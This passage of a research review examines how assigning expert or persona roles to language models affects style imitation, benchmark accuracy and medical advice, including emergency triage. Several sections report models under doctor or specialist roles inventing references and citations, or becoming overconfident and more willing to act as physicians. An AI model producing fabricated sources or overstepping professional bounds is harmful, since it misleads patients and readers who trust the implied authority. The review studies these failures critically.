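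The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports O'Sullivan's finding that human and model-written fiction form separate clusters under Delta, even when the models imitate named authors. This is despite the fact that famous authors should be easier to imitate, because the training text includes their books and essays about them. Further training on an author's work appears to help more than naming the author in a prompt. In *Beyond Profile* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 638 essays by the Chinese writer Lu Xun. When it rewrote plain sentences in his style, it scored 0.937 for style matching, compared with 0.471 for GPT-4o. However, the test sentences came from the same collection of essays, so the model may have remembered some of the originals.

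Writing samples do not always work better than a description. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) had a small model answer everyday questions as particular people, then tried to predict each person's personality type from the answers. With five of the person's posts in the prompt, the AUC was 0.592. Naming the person's traits gave 0.651, although the same software had supplied the traits and graded the answers, which favoured this method. A set of numbers learned from the person's posts and fed directly into the network gave 0.754. A few words can describe personality, which is a coarser target than style, but nobody could describe stylistic habits such as their own rate of participial clauses.

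### Caricature

A model can also exaggerate an expert's voice. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define a caricature as output that makes its subject identifiable and exaggerates the traits that do so. Their test compares three sets of a model's own outputs. For a cardiologist asked about choosing a laptop, these would be answers about laptops in the role, answers with no particular role, and text in the role with no topic.

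The first step is to train a classifier to tell the laptop answers with the role from those without it. If it can't, there is no caricature. If it can, the next step finds the words that distinguish the text with only a role from the text with only a topic, and uses them to define a scale between "cardiologist" and "laptop". With s as a set's average position on that scale,

exaggeration = [s(role and topic) − s(topic only)] / [s(role only) − s(topic only)].

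If s is 0.3 for the role and topic together, 0.1 for the topic alone and 0.5 for the role alone, the exaggeration is 0.5. A score of 0 means the answer focuses on laptops as much as anyone's would, and a score near 1 means it is mostly about being a cardiologist. When Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, it caricatured political and marginalised groups the most, especially on broad, uncontroversial topics. When asked to answer as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, it wrote mainly about identity.

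This test is easy to run because it needs no human writing, but it can't show whether the output exaggerates the experts' style or matches it. Real cardiologists may also mention hearts when they discuss laptops. The test would also work poorly for a question about chest pain, because the role and the topic share most of their vocabulary.

A simpler check is possible with real experts' text. Let D be a feature's rate in the default assistant's answers, R its rate under the role prompt, and H its rate in the experts' writing. Then (R − D) / (H − D) is 1 if the role moves the model exactly to the experts' rate, and more than 1 if it overshoots. If "dyspnoea" occurs 0.5 times per 1,000 words by default, 5 times in the role, and 2 times in cardiologists' own answers, the ratio is 3. A classifier trained to recognise cardiologists could miss this overshoot, because it might score an answer stuffed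 with "dyspnoea" even higher than a real cardiologist's.

Few studies have measured this kind of overshoot for professions, but models do exaggerate styles. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the opening of a memoir, it continued with far more descriptive adjectives than the author had used, while Llama 3.1 stayed close to the original. In the essays Bakhshi studied, models grouped things in threes nearly twice as often as human experts did.

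A model can also caricature experts by making every answer equally typical, and averages can hide this. Real experts vary. The amount of hedging, for example, differed across the *British Medical Journal* papers. A model that hedged at the papers' average rate in every answer would match the average but still imitate the group poorly. Comparing the spread of each feature as well as its mean would reveal the problem. Readers sometimes notice it without counting anything. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), one participant correctly suspected that a news article written by GPT-4o was AI-generated because "every expert speaks the same way".

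## Whether an expert role improves test scores

To test whether a role prompt makes answers more correct, researchers give a model questions that have an answer key, once with a role and once without, and subtract:

advantage = accuracy with the role − accuracy with no role.

Studies since 2023 have produced conflicting results on whether this number is above zero for expert roles, partly because the early studies left out the second term or measured something other than accuracy.

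### Early successes

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave exam questions from MMLU to Vicuna-13B, a small chat model of the time. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were an expert in a subject such as high school computer science. The researchers counted the letter from A to D that the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The model scored best as an expert in the exact subject, less well as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and worst as an expert from another field. This order held in all four groups of subjects, but not in every subject. In high school macroeconomics, for example, the model did little better than guessing even as an expert in that subject.

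The comparison included neutral roles such as "student" and "average person", but no condition without a role, so the gap between experts could mean that the right expertise raises scores or that the wrong expertise lowers them. Another experiment in the same paper shows how much a role can lower accuracy. ChatGPT described car models in the voice of people of different ages, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier identified about 4% of the photographs correctly with a two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% with a 20-year-old's.

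*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used much longer roles. For each request, GPT-3.5 first wrote a paragraph about the ideal person to answer it, such as a physicist with "an in-depth understanding of the composition and structure of atoms", and then answered as that person. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones. It rated the expert's answer better in 48.5% of cases, the ordinary answer better in 23%, and the rest as ties.

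"ExpertPrompting" says that giving a model a detailed description of an expert to answer as can "drastically" improve the quality of its answers, but the paper did not check those answers against an answer key. The expert answers were also 28% longer than answers given without a role, averaging 138 words against 108, and a judge may mistake length for thoroughness. A one-line instruction to answer as an expert in the field left the length unchanged, so the detailed description probably caused the extra length.

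### Larger tests with a control

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing control, a prompt with no role. They tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother". The study used nine open models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. None of the roles did significantly better than no role, and some did worse.

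Matching the role to the subject raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points compared with a mismatched role. This supports Salewski and colleagues' finding that matched roles score higher, but the effect is too small to matter to most users. The mixture theory predicts a small effect for exam questions because they are usually written in specialist prose already.

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy would rise significantly if someone could pick the best of the 162 roles for each question, but this would happen even if the roles had only random effects. Suppose that on 10% of the questions, any change of wording makes a model choose at random between the right answer and a wrong one. Each role then gets about half of those questions right. With 162 roles, at least one will almost certainly be right on each question, so choosing the best role afterwards adds about five points even though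 no role is better than another. When Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to choose a role in advance, most did barely better than a random choice. On Qwen2.5-72B, the selection methods did worse than random.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested ExpertPrompting on 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand for errors. Across six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the expert role raised accuracy by about one point on average, which was not statistically significant (p = .21). If the answers are independent, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of two and a half points, which rules out a drastic improvement in accuracy. The original ExpertPrompting paper measured a judge's preference, not accuracy, so both results can be true.

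### Separating the role from its wording

Any change to a prompt can move a score a little, so a difference between "doctor" and "lawyer" may have nothing to do with medicine or law. To control for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared the spread of scores across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" with the spread across 162 real roles, on seven models and three tests. Scores varied more across the real roles in every case, so models respond to a role's meaning as well as its wording.

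The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, where GPT-3.5's best and worst roles were 38.6 points apart. The worst role was a person with a fascist ideology, and the best was an asexual person. Being asexual has no obvious bearing on misconceptions, so a role's meaning can affect scores even when it seems irrelevant to the test. GPT-4's scores varied least, with an average gap of 4.6 points across the three tests. On MMLU, scores rose with the role's level of education, from people who had only finished high school to college-educated people to graduates.

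Expert roles had mixed results. On psychology questions, "psychologist" ranked first and the prompt without a role ranked third. On law and computer science questions, the best expert role beat the prompt without a role, but the average expert role did not. On health questions, the prompt without a role got the most correct answers. The 11 healthcare roles had an average rank of 58.6, and the best of them came fourth. Ranks can exaggerate small differences when scores are close, and the healthcare group included a veterinarian and an orthodontist. Answering exam questions is also a different task from deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Across all of MMLU, the prompt without a role again ranked first, and "psychologist" fell to 56th.

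### What a role ought to do

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) propose that a matching expert role should never lower a model's accuracy, that an irrelevant detail in the role should not change it, and that roles differing in a relevant trait should score in the expected order. They measure the first with the advantage defined above, the second with the worst advantage among several irrelevant roles, and the third with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the roles' scores are in exactly the expected order and −1 if they are in exactly the reverse order.

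They tested nine open models from 2024 on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the type of expert, matching roles did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with accuracy rising significantly on 37% of the tasks and falling significantly on none when another model wrote a fairly specific role for each question, such as "an expert in ancient history". But very narrow roles ("an expert in Minoan civilization") lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on 22% of the tasks and raised it on half as many. Across all models, the specific and very narrow roles brought small but significant gains, while broad roles like "an expert in history" did not. Roles tended to have a positive or neutral effect in history, but a negative or neutral one in physics and engineering.

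The irrelevant details were names ("Your name is Gustavo") and favourite colours. Depending on the model, they changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Taking the worst of several roles inflates these rates. With six colours, independent tests at the usual 5% level would show a false drop on about 14% of tasks, the same as the lowest rate for any model. Luck cannot explain the 59% rate, though, and a separate analysis showed that names and colours lowered accuracy on average.

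Larger models were no less sensitive to these details. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having it answer first without a role and then revise, helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters and made the smaller ones worse.

This sensitivity makes small gains from expert roles hard to interpret. If "Your favorite color is green" can change a score, then a one-point gain from "You are an expert in biology" is weak evidence that the expertise helped. The role's position in the prompt can also affect the score. In one comparison in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), the score on a set of algebra problems with a mathematics educator's role was 66.1% when the role followed the question and 70.9% when part of the role came before the question and part after. On a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, the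 position changed the score by less than half a point.

Demographic roles also have inconsistent effects. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested 21 of them on labelling hate speech. Eleven significantly improved one model's labels, while 16 significantly worsened another's.

### Experts and toddlers

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, December 2025), a Wharton School report, is the most direct test of the dispute. It tested six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The researchers asked each question repeatedly because a model's answer can vary between runs. They compared prompts that gave no role with prompts that assigned a matching expert role ("you are a physics expert" for a physics problem), a mismatched expert role (the same role for a law problem) or a low-knowledge role,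 such as a layperson, a young child or a toddler.

Expert roles that matched the questions' subject made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved. Mismatched expert roles had small, sometimes harmful effects, and low-knowledge roles often lowered accuracy. Roles can therefore lower accuracy much more reliably than they can raise it.

A possible explanation is that the default assistant already answers about as well as the network can. Post-training rewards correct answers in the default voice, and the model seems able to use what experts wrote when it answers in that voice. If this is right, other simple changes to the prompt shouldn't raise scores either. Vaugrante and colleagues tested several on the same 750 questions. Asking the model to think step by step made no difference on average, and adding an emotional plea such as "This is very important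 to my career" raised scores by an insignificant one point. But stating the question twice significantly improved both of the Llama 3 models they tested. So those two models weren't answering as well as they could by default, even though the expert role brought little or no improvement overall. None of these changes significantly improved the other four models overall, which is consistent with this explanation.

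The asymmetry may also have a simpler cause. A role prompt can lead a model to withhold facts it has learned, as when it plays a toddler, but playing a physicist can't give it facts it never learned. The toddler's lower score would then show that the model followed the instruction. The network in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment could switch between true and false answers to suit the author, but an assistant that gives the true answer by default can only switch to a false one.

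Models are also not very good at imitating people who know less than they do. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) gave five models the role of Norwegian fifth-graders in a reading test. Real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 in the role answered 97.4% and the other four models at least 95.6%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores without the role, so the role may have lowered them slightly. Kang and colleagues add that models have trouble attempting a problem by a wrong method that a real student might use. A low-knowledge role can therefore lower a model's score on graduate-level questions and still leave it far above the people it is supposed to imitate.

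### A study that found harm

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reached a more negative conclusion. They report that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without an expert role to 68.0% with a minimal one ("You are a mathematician") and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. The full test has 14,042 questions, so chance can't explain drops of this size. They suggest that the role puts the model into a mode for following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. They attribute the effect of roles to instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

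Their scoring method allows another explanation. Like Salewski and colleagues, they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model never wrote an answer or worked through the problem. A long role could disturb the choice of letter without affecting what the model would say in a conversation. The full results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest something like this happened. Its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

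The role in that case described a helpful assistant, not an expert in social science. The researchers wrote expert roles only for STEM and the humanities, and used the helpful-assistant description for the other two groups of subjects. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, those two groups accounted for the entire drop in its average score from 71.7% to 69.0%. Its scores in STEM and the humanities, where it was given expert roles, stayed at 68.3% and 63.6%. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 14 points in both STEM and the humanities, so the harm isn't limited to the helpful-assistant description. But it also lost 4.4 points on average when the researchers just emptied its system prompt, which suggests that its scores in this test setup are sensitive to any change in that prompt.

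Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks in eight categories, where another language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. They report that long expert roles raised the average grade by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for STEM, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. Each category has only ten tasks, so one or two answers can change its average considerably. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, the extraction gain was only 0.20. In STEM, that model did as well with an empty system prompt (8.60) as with the expert role (8.55), and worse with the standard prompt (7.95). The standard prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant", is itself a role, so the STEM gain may have come from removing it.

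The judge may also have rewarded format. Hu and colleagues say that the STEM role produces a structured format closer to what the judge expects, without adding new facts. In one example, an email requesting feedback on a financial report scored 7 without a role and 9 with a professional writer's role, which added a subject line and a numbered list. Such changes improve an email but would not correct a wrong answer about physics. In another example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got the problem wrong in the role of a mathematician.

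Two of the models had learned to reason step by step from the outputs of a larger model. Nearly any role improved their grades for reasoning, coding and STEM. The matching expert did little or no better than a random one, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the expertise.

### Does a measured effect carry over?

Even a well-measured effect may hold only for one model and one way of phrasing the role. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied this with questions about opinions and decisions, which have no correct answer. They changed one attribute of a role at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference between answers A and B moved:

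effect = log [p(A) / p(B)] with one value − log [p(A) / p(B)] with the other.

If the change moves the model from an even split to 60% for A and 40% for B, the effect is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and its post-trained version. For each pair, they used 181 questions to estimate how much post-training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then used these estimates to predict the effects on 45 new questions. In the OLMo-3 pair, the estimates reduced the prediction error by 3.1 points more than assuming that every effect had changed by the same factor, where a point is 1% of the total squared size of the effects. Estimates borrowed from the other six pairs, adjusted only for overall strength, did 1.8 points worse on average than that assumption.

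In all six pairs that tested a reworded role, a pattern fitted to the new wording also predicted significantly better than the old pattern, even after the researchers adjusted the old pattern's strength. The old pattern often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt changed. The researchers write that effects can be "predictable without being portable". They did not test accuracy, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's isolated gain in the Wharton study and the conflicting results for demographic roles suggest that effects on accuracy don't transfer reliably either.

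### Models released in 2026

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from older models. Salewski and colleagues used models from 2023. Zheng and colleagues, Vaugrante and colleagues, and the two studies led by Luz de Araujo used models from 2024 or earlier. Hu and colleagues published in 2026, but their models date from early 2025 or before and have only 7 or 8 billion active parameters, or a few billion more. The results may not hold for much stronger systems, which have less to gain on old exams and may handle irrelevant details differently.

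Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, did test newer models. They took real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role and a task, and made two versions that differed only in whether the role was there. They also added instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. A language model, Qwen3.5-397B, graded the other qualities using checklists written from the version without the role. The table shows the change that the role made, in percentage points of each scale:

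| | Expert depth | Correctness | Obeying exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |

The last column is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. All eight models in the study followed exact instructions less often with a role, and answer length did not explain the decline. In one example from the paper, a model had to write a short emergency guideline on heart failure without commas and with a title in a set format. The answer written in a cardiologist's role showed more expertise, but it broke the formatting rules and included a made-up reference.

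The gain in expert depth is also fairly solid. It remained after adjusting for length, and human graders largely agreed with the judge about it. For one question about detecting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries, adding "as a data scientist" to the prompt raised the depth grade from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The answer with the role warned that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, while the other described a generic prediction program.

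The correctness column is much weaker evidence because there was no answer key and the judge recorded the largest gain for its own answers. When Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models regrade 200 of the pairs, the gain in depth remained positive, but whether the role raised or lowered correctness depended on which company's model was judging.

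## What a doctor's role changes in medical answers

Exam questions leave little room for professional conduct, because the only decision is which answer is right. Someone advising a patient must also decide how urgently the patient needs care, how strongly to warn them and when to refer them to somebody else. Professions have norms for these decisions, so medical advice is a good place to look for effects of a doctor's role that exam answers wouldn't show.

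### Advice and explanation

In Xiao and colleagues' test, an expert role made GPT-4o mini's answers deeper but less clear. The 38 roles, including the cardiologist, came from medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and the researchers compared four conditions. One had no role, and another had a single line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The other two used role prompts that the researchers had prepared. Software picked the prompt closest in meaning to the question, or a second language model chose one from a shortlist. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not know which condition had produced an answer. These are its average grades out of five:

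| | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.69 | 4.90 |
| One-line expert role | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.63 | 4.72 |
| Prepared role, picked by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 4.51 |
| Prepared role, picked by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.81 | 4.55 |

All three kinds of role produced this trade-off, with little change in accuracy. The safety grades, which are more informative about conduct, fell slightly with the one-line role and rose only with the prepared prompts. Xiao and colleagues wrote those prompts to encourage professional terminology and a communication style suited to the field, so some of the added depth and caution may come from following instructions.

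Roles did best on requests for advice. On the 850 advisory questions, answers given with a role picked by a model averaged 4.403 across all six qualities, compared with 4.376 for answers without a role. On the 284 questions that asked for an explanation, answers with a role averaged 4.319 and those without one 4.435, a loss about four times as large as the gain on advice. Across all medical questions, answers with the same kind of role scored 4.457, compared with 4.394 without a role.

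The answers with prepared roles were also much longer, with more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. A norm of caution should produce caveats and recommendations, and for a person with chest pain they may be worth some loss of clarity. But a high safety grade from an AI judge doesn't show that the right patients were told to go to hospital.

### Emergency roles in triage

Triage, sorting patients by how urgently they need care, tests conduct more directly. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave models the details of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. They also included 201 routine cases described by symptoms. The model had to choose whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care.

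All five models had medical training. Four were versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifth was MedGemma-27B. The four conditions differed only in one sentence of the system prompt. In three of them, the sentence assigned the model the role of an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse or a helpful assistant, and in the fourth it was left out.

The physician and nurse roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases but often lowered it in the routine cases. In their abstract, Abdullahi and colleagues call the loss comparable to the gain, but in their results they report a loss of about 10 points.

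Even the smaller figure is far larger than most effects of expert roles on exam scores. Both roles came from an emergency department, so the losses don't show that medical roles in general are bad for routine care. The study didn't include a family doctor's role, which might have done better.

### Better judgment or a lower threshold

Emergency staff learn to rule out dangerous causes first. A model that followed this norm would call more cases urgent. Its accuracy would rise wherever most cases are urgent, even if it had become no better at distinguishing urgent cases from non-urgent ones.

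Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can't tell urgent cases from others at all. It calls 60% of cases urgent at random without a role, and 80% with an emergency physician's role. If p is the share of cases that really are urgent and u is the share that the model calls urgent, then

accuracy = p × u + (1 − p) × (1 − u).

| Cases that are urgent | Accuracy with no role | Accuracy with the role |
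|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 74% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |

The role raises accuracy by 16 points in the first setting and lowers it by 16 in the second, although the model has no diagnostic skill in either. If every case were urgent, accuracy would equal u, and the role would raise it by the full 20 points.

Results from real models look similar. Abdullahi and colleagues found that medical roles raised the share of cases that a model marked as high urgency by up to 21 points. If nearly all the suspected stroke patients needed emergency care, accuracy on those patients is almost the same as the share sent to emergency care, so a model could gain 20 points by sending more of them there, without any extra skill.

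Most of the other reported measures can't separate skill from a lower threshold either. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, improved by about 20 points in the emergency cases and got worse in the routine ones. The random model would show the same pattern if it always reported 90% confidence. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy would shrink from 32 points to 16 in the emergency cases and grow from 48 to 64 in the routine ones. The researchers also checked how often a model's written answer matched the option it gave the highest probability. That can help show whether a role changed the decision or only the writing, but not whether the decision improved.

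Another measure was the ratio of over-triage errors (too urgent) to under-triage errors (not urgent enough). Medical roles raised this ratio by up to 0.76. In the example where 90% of cases are urgent, the ratio rises from 6/36, or 0.17, to 8/18, or 0.44, again without any skill.

Accuracy and this ratio can together show whether a model can tell urgent cases from the others, if researchers report both for the same cases and state how many were urgent. In the example, 74% accuracy means that 26 of every 100 cases are errors, and a ratio of 0.44 means that 8 of those are over-triaged and 18 under-triaged. The model therefore caught 72 of the 90 urgent cases (80%) and raised a false alarm in 8 of the other 10 (also 80%). Because the two rates are equal, the model can't tell the groups apart. The calculation is harder for the real study, which had three levels of care and reported the ratio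 for triage as a whole instead of for each setting.

A simpler test would calculate the AUC from the probability that the model gives to emergency care. The AUC depends only on how well this probability ranks urgent cases above the others, so moving the threshold does not change it. Abdullahi and colleagues already computed these probabilities to measure calibration. Without such a test, the opposite results in the two settings make a lower threshold the more likely main explanation, because better judgment should not have made the routine decisions worse.

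A lower threshold for sending patients to hospital can still be the right choice. Among 100 patients of whom 10 need urgent care, the random model misses four without the role and two with it, while the number it sends to hospital needlessly rises from 54 to 72. If one missed emergency is more than nine times as bad as one needless visit, the role does more good than harm, even though accuracy falls to 26%. But sending all 100 patients would then be better still, because a model that can't tell patients apart can never improve on treating everyone the same way.

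### Cautious roles and clinicians' ratings

Abdullahi and colleagues tried describing the emergency physician as "cautious" or "bold", but the adjectives had inconsistent effects on the threshold for high urgency. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B marked 72% of cases as high urgency in the cautious role and 69% in the bold one, while MedGemma marked 85% and 87%. In three of the five models, both adjectives raised the share slightly compared with the plain physician role. "Cautious" may be too ambiguous, since a doctor can be cautious about missing a stroke or about alarming a healthy patient.

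The researchers also used 466 open-ended questions designed to draw out unsafe advice. In each, the user claimed to have no access to proper care and said a friend had told them the idea was fine. Three language models ranked the answers for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. On average, they ranked answers given under medical roles above those given under non-medical roles. Their rankings showed little agreement on individual cases, and two of the three models had generated some of the answers they ranked.

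Among the exceptions to the average, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B's answers to questions about unlicensed medical practice ranked higher for both safety and helpfulness with no role than with the emergency physician role. A model told that it is a physician may be more willing to act as one. Abdullahi and colleagues similarly suggest that a professional role can make a model overconfident.

Three clinicians, all co-authors, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced each. When they were at least 50% confident in a choice about safety, they preferred the medical role 77.5% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is based on only 16 responses. When they judged the quality of the reasoning in triage answers, they had low confidence in 95.9% of responses,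 so the researchers could not calculate a kappa.

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' ratings validate the AI judges on safety, but the researchers' selection of cases casts doubt on this. In half the cases, all three AI judges had preferred a medical role, and in the other half all three had preferred a non-medical one. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would therefore have chosen the medical role about half the time. The clinicians chose it 77.5% of the time, which supports the role but also suggests that they often disagreed with the judges, unless they were confident mainly about the cases where the judges had preferred a medical role.

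### Specialists

In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared four increasingly specialised roles: an AI assistant, a medical assistant, a neurologist and an expert epileptologist (an epilepsy specialist). The models read 1,269 short descriptions of seizures and estimated which of seven brain regions each seizure had started in. Lip-smacking, for instance, suggests the temporal lobe. The correct answers came from patients whose seizures stopped after surgeons removed the region.

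GPT-4's F1 score was 13.68% higher in the role of an epileptologist than in the role of an AI assistant, and the score of Mixtral, an open model, was 4.47% higher. Both models date from 2023. These are among the larger gains reported for an expert role, but the comparison did not include a prompt without a role. As in triage, some of the gain could also come from a change in how often the model names the most common region.

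The epileptologist's role also made the models more confident, by 9% for GPT-4 and 8% for Mixtral. Dani and colleagues measured confidence by how much a model concentrated its estimate on a few regions. Greater confidence is useful only if accuracy rises to match, and Mixtral became noticeably more confident but only slightly more accurate.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) compared more specialties. Ten open models used hospital discharge summaries to assign the main diagnosis to one of 17 disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory. A specialist role that matched the correct group raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points over no role. A specialist role from the wrong field made almost no difference in the Qwen models and changed accuracy by at most about two points in the instruction-tuned Gemma models.

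However, the matched role reveals part of the answer because the researchers chose it from the answer key. The model was told it was a heart specialist only when the correct answer was "circulatory". Because the wrong role did no harm, the researchers infer that models rely on their own clinical concepts, but hints could produce the same pattern. When a model assigns similar probabilities to two groups, a hint toward the correct one can determine its answer, while a hint toward one of the other 15 is unlikely to change it.

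The list of options printed in the paper also pairs several groups with the wrong code numbers. In ICD-9, the study's coding system, 390–459 covers circulatory disease, but the list puts that range beside the sense organs. Naming the right organ system could help a model choose the correct group despite these errors. In a real hospital, software may legitimately know which department is treating a patient. The role then helps by supplying information about the patient, but simply stating the department could supply the same information.

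The result was different when a model wrote advice. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about muscles, bones and joints with no role, as the matching specialist, and as a specialist from another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers without knowing the roles. They preferred no role to the matching specialist by 41 to 23, and the matching specialist to the other specialist by 36 to 24, with some ties. If the judgments were independent, a split as uneven as 41 to 23 would happen by chance about 3% of the time, but both raters saw the same cases, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

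These preferences conflict with the small advantage roles had in medicine when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. The answering models and questions also differed, so the conflict could have several causes. One possibility is that human readers rate long, technical answers lower than an AI judge does.

### Authority without competence

*OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tests models as virtual specialists in tumour boards, the meetings where doctors from several fields discuss a cancer patient. Across 4,844 questions, the best of nine open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3.43 out of 5 for clinical equivalence to the real specialists' replies. Depending on the model, critical errors occurred at rates from 5.6% to 43.5%, and unsupported claims from 10.0% to 74.5%. The test shows how often a reader who trusted the role would be misled, but not whether the role caused any of these errors.

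A model can make this worse by following a professional norm in form only. When the prompt asked for sources, the models in the epilepsy study cited them, as research papers do, but some correct diagnoses came with invented evidence. In a sample of 81 answers, Dani and colleagues found that GPT-4's citations were accurate 76% of the time and Mixtral's 19%.

A professional title makes people more willing to believe a health claim. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, showed 180 people health posts on the social network X. Adding "Dr." or "MD" to the sender's name made the posts significantly more credible, but a link to a scientific source and a relevant profile description made no significant difference. On average, readers moved about 18% of the way toward full trust in the claim after a post with "Dr.",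 compared with 0.3% after one from an ordinary user. The finding matters for any company that gives its chatbot a doctor's title, although the posts were not AI answers. Shekar and colleagues found that participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them.

The evidence on wording is less clear. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a theoretical paper, lists technical terms, organised reasoning and a confident tone as cues that lead readers to infer expertise. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), respondents said the objective tone of AI answers increased their trust. But people are often wrong about what influences them, so experiments are better evidence.

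In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes and other common complaints. Some answers were worded confidently and others tentatively, and five gave wrong advice. Depending on the complaint, 11% to 36% of participants judged the wrong advice to be accurate, including 27% for chest pain. The wording seemed to matter little. All five wrong answers were rated as sounding less confident (3.9 to 4.3 out of 7) than any of the ten right ones (4.8 to 5.8), so people may have thought an answer sounded confident when it matched what they already believed. The researchers didn't vary tone and accuracy independently, and no clinician checked which answers were wrong.

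Where a false claim appears can also affect how credible it seems. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people two true and two false health texts. On a five-point scale, the false texts averaged 2.17 as an online article, 2.56 as a chatbot's reply and 2.83 as a forum post, all below the middle of the scale. The format made no significant difference to ratings of the true texts. The forum post had a username that suggested health expertise, which may have contributed to its higher score.

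None of these experiments isolates professional wording in a wrong answer. To do that, researchers could give different readers the same bad advice in two voices, as in this invented pair about chest pain on the stairs:

> It's probably just a pulled muscle. Leave it a couple of weeks and see how you go.

> The presentation is most consistent with musculoskeletal chest wall pain. Conservative management for two weeks is appropriate.

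Both answers could delay treatment for angina. If more readers followed the second, a role prompt that produced such wording could do harm without adding errors. Studies make this plausible but don't show how large the effect would be.

Disclaimers are an unreliable remedy. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), moving a disclaimer within the text did not significantly change how much readers said it influenced them. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for those without.

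## How roles are represented inside the network

A model's answers can show that a role prompt had an effect, but not how the network produced it. In open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can measure how those numbers change when the prompt assigns a role. They can also alter the numbers directly and see what happens to the answer.

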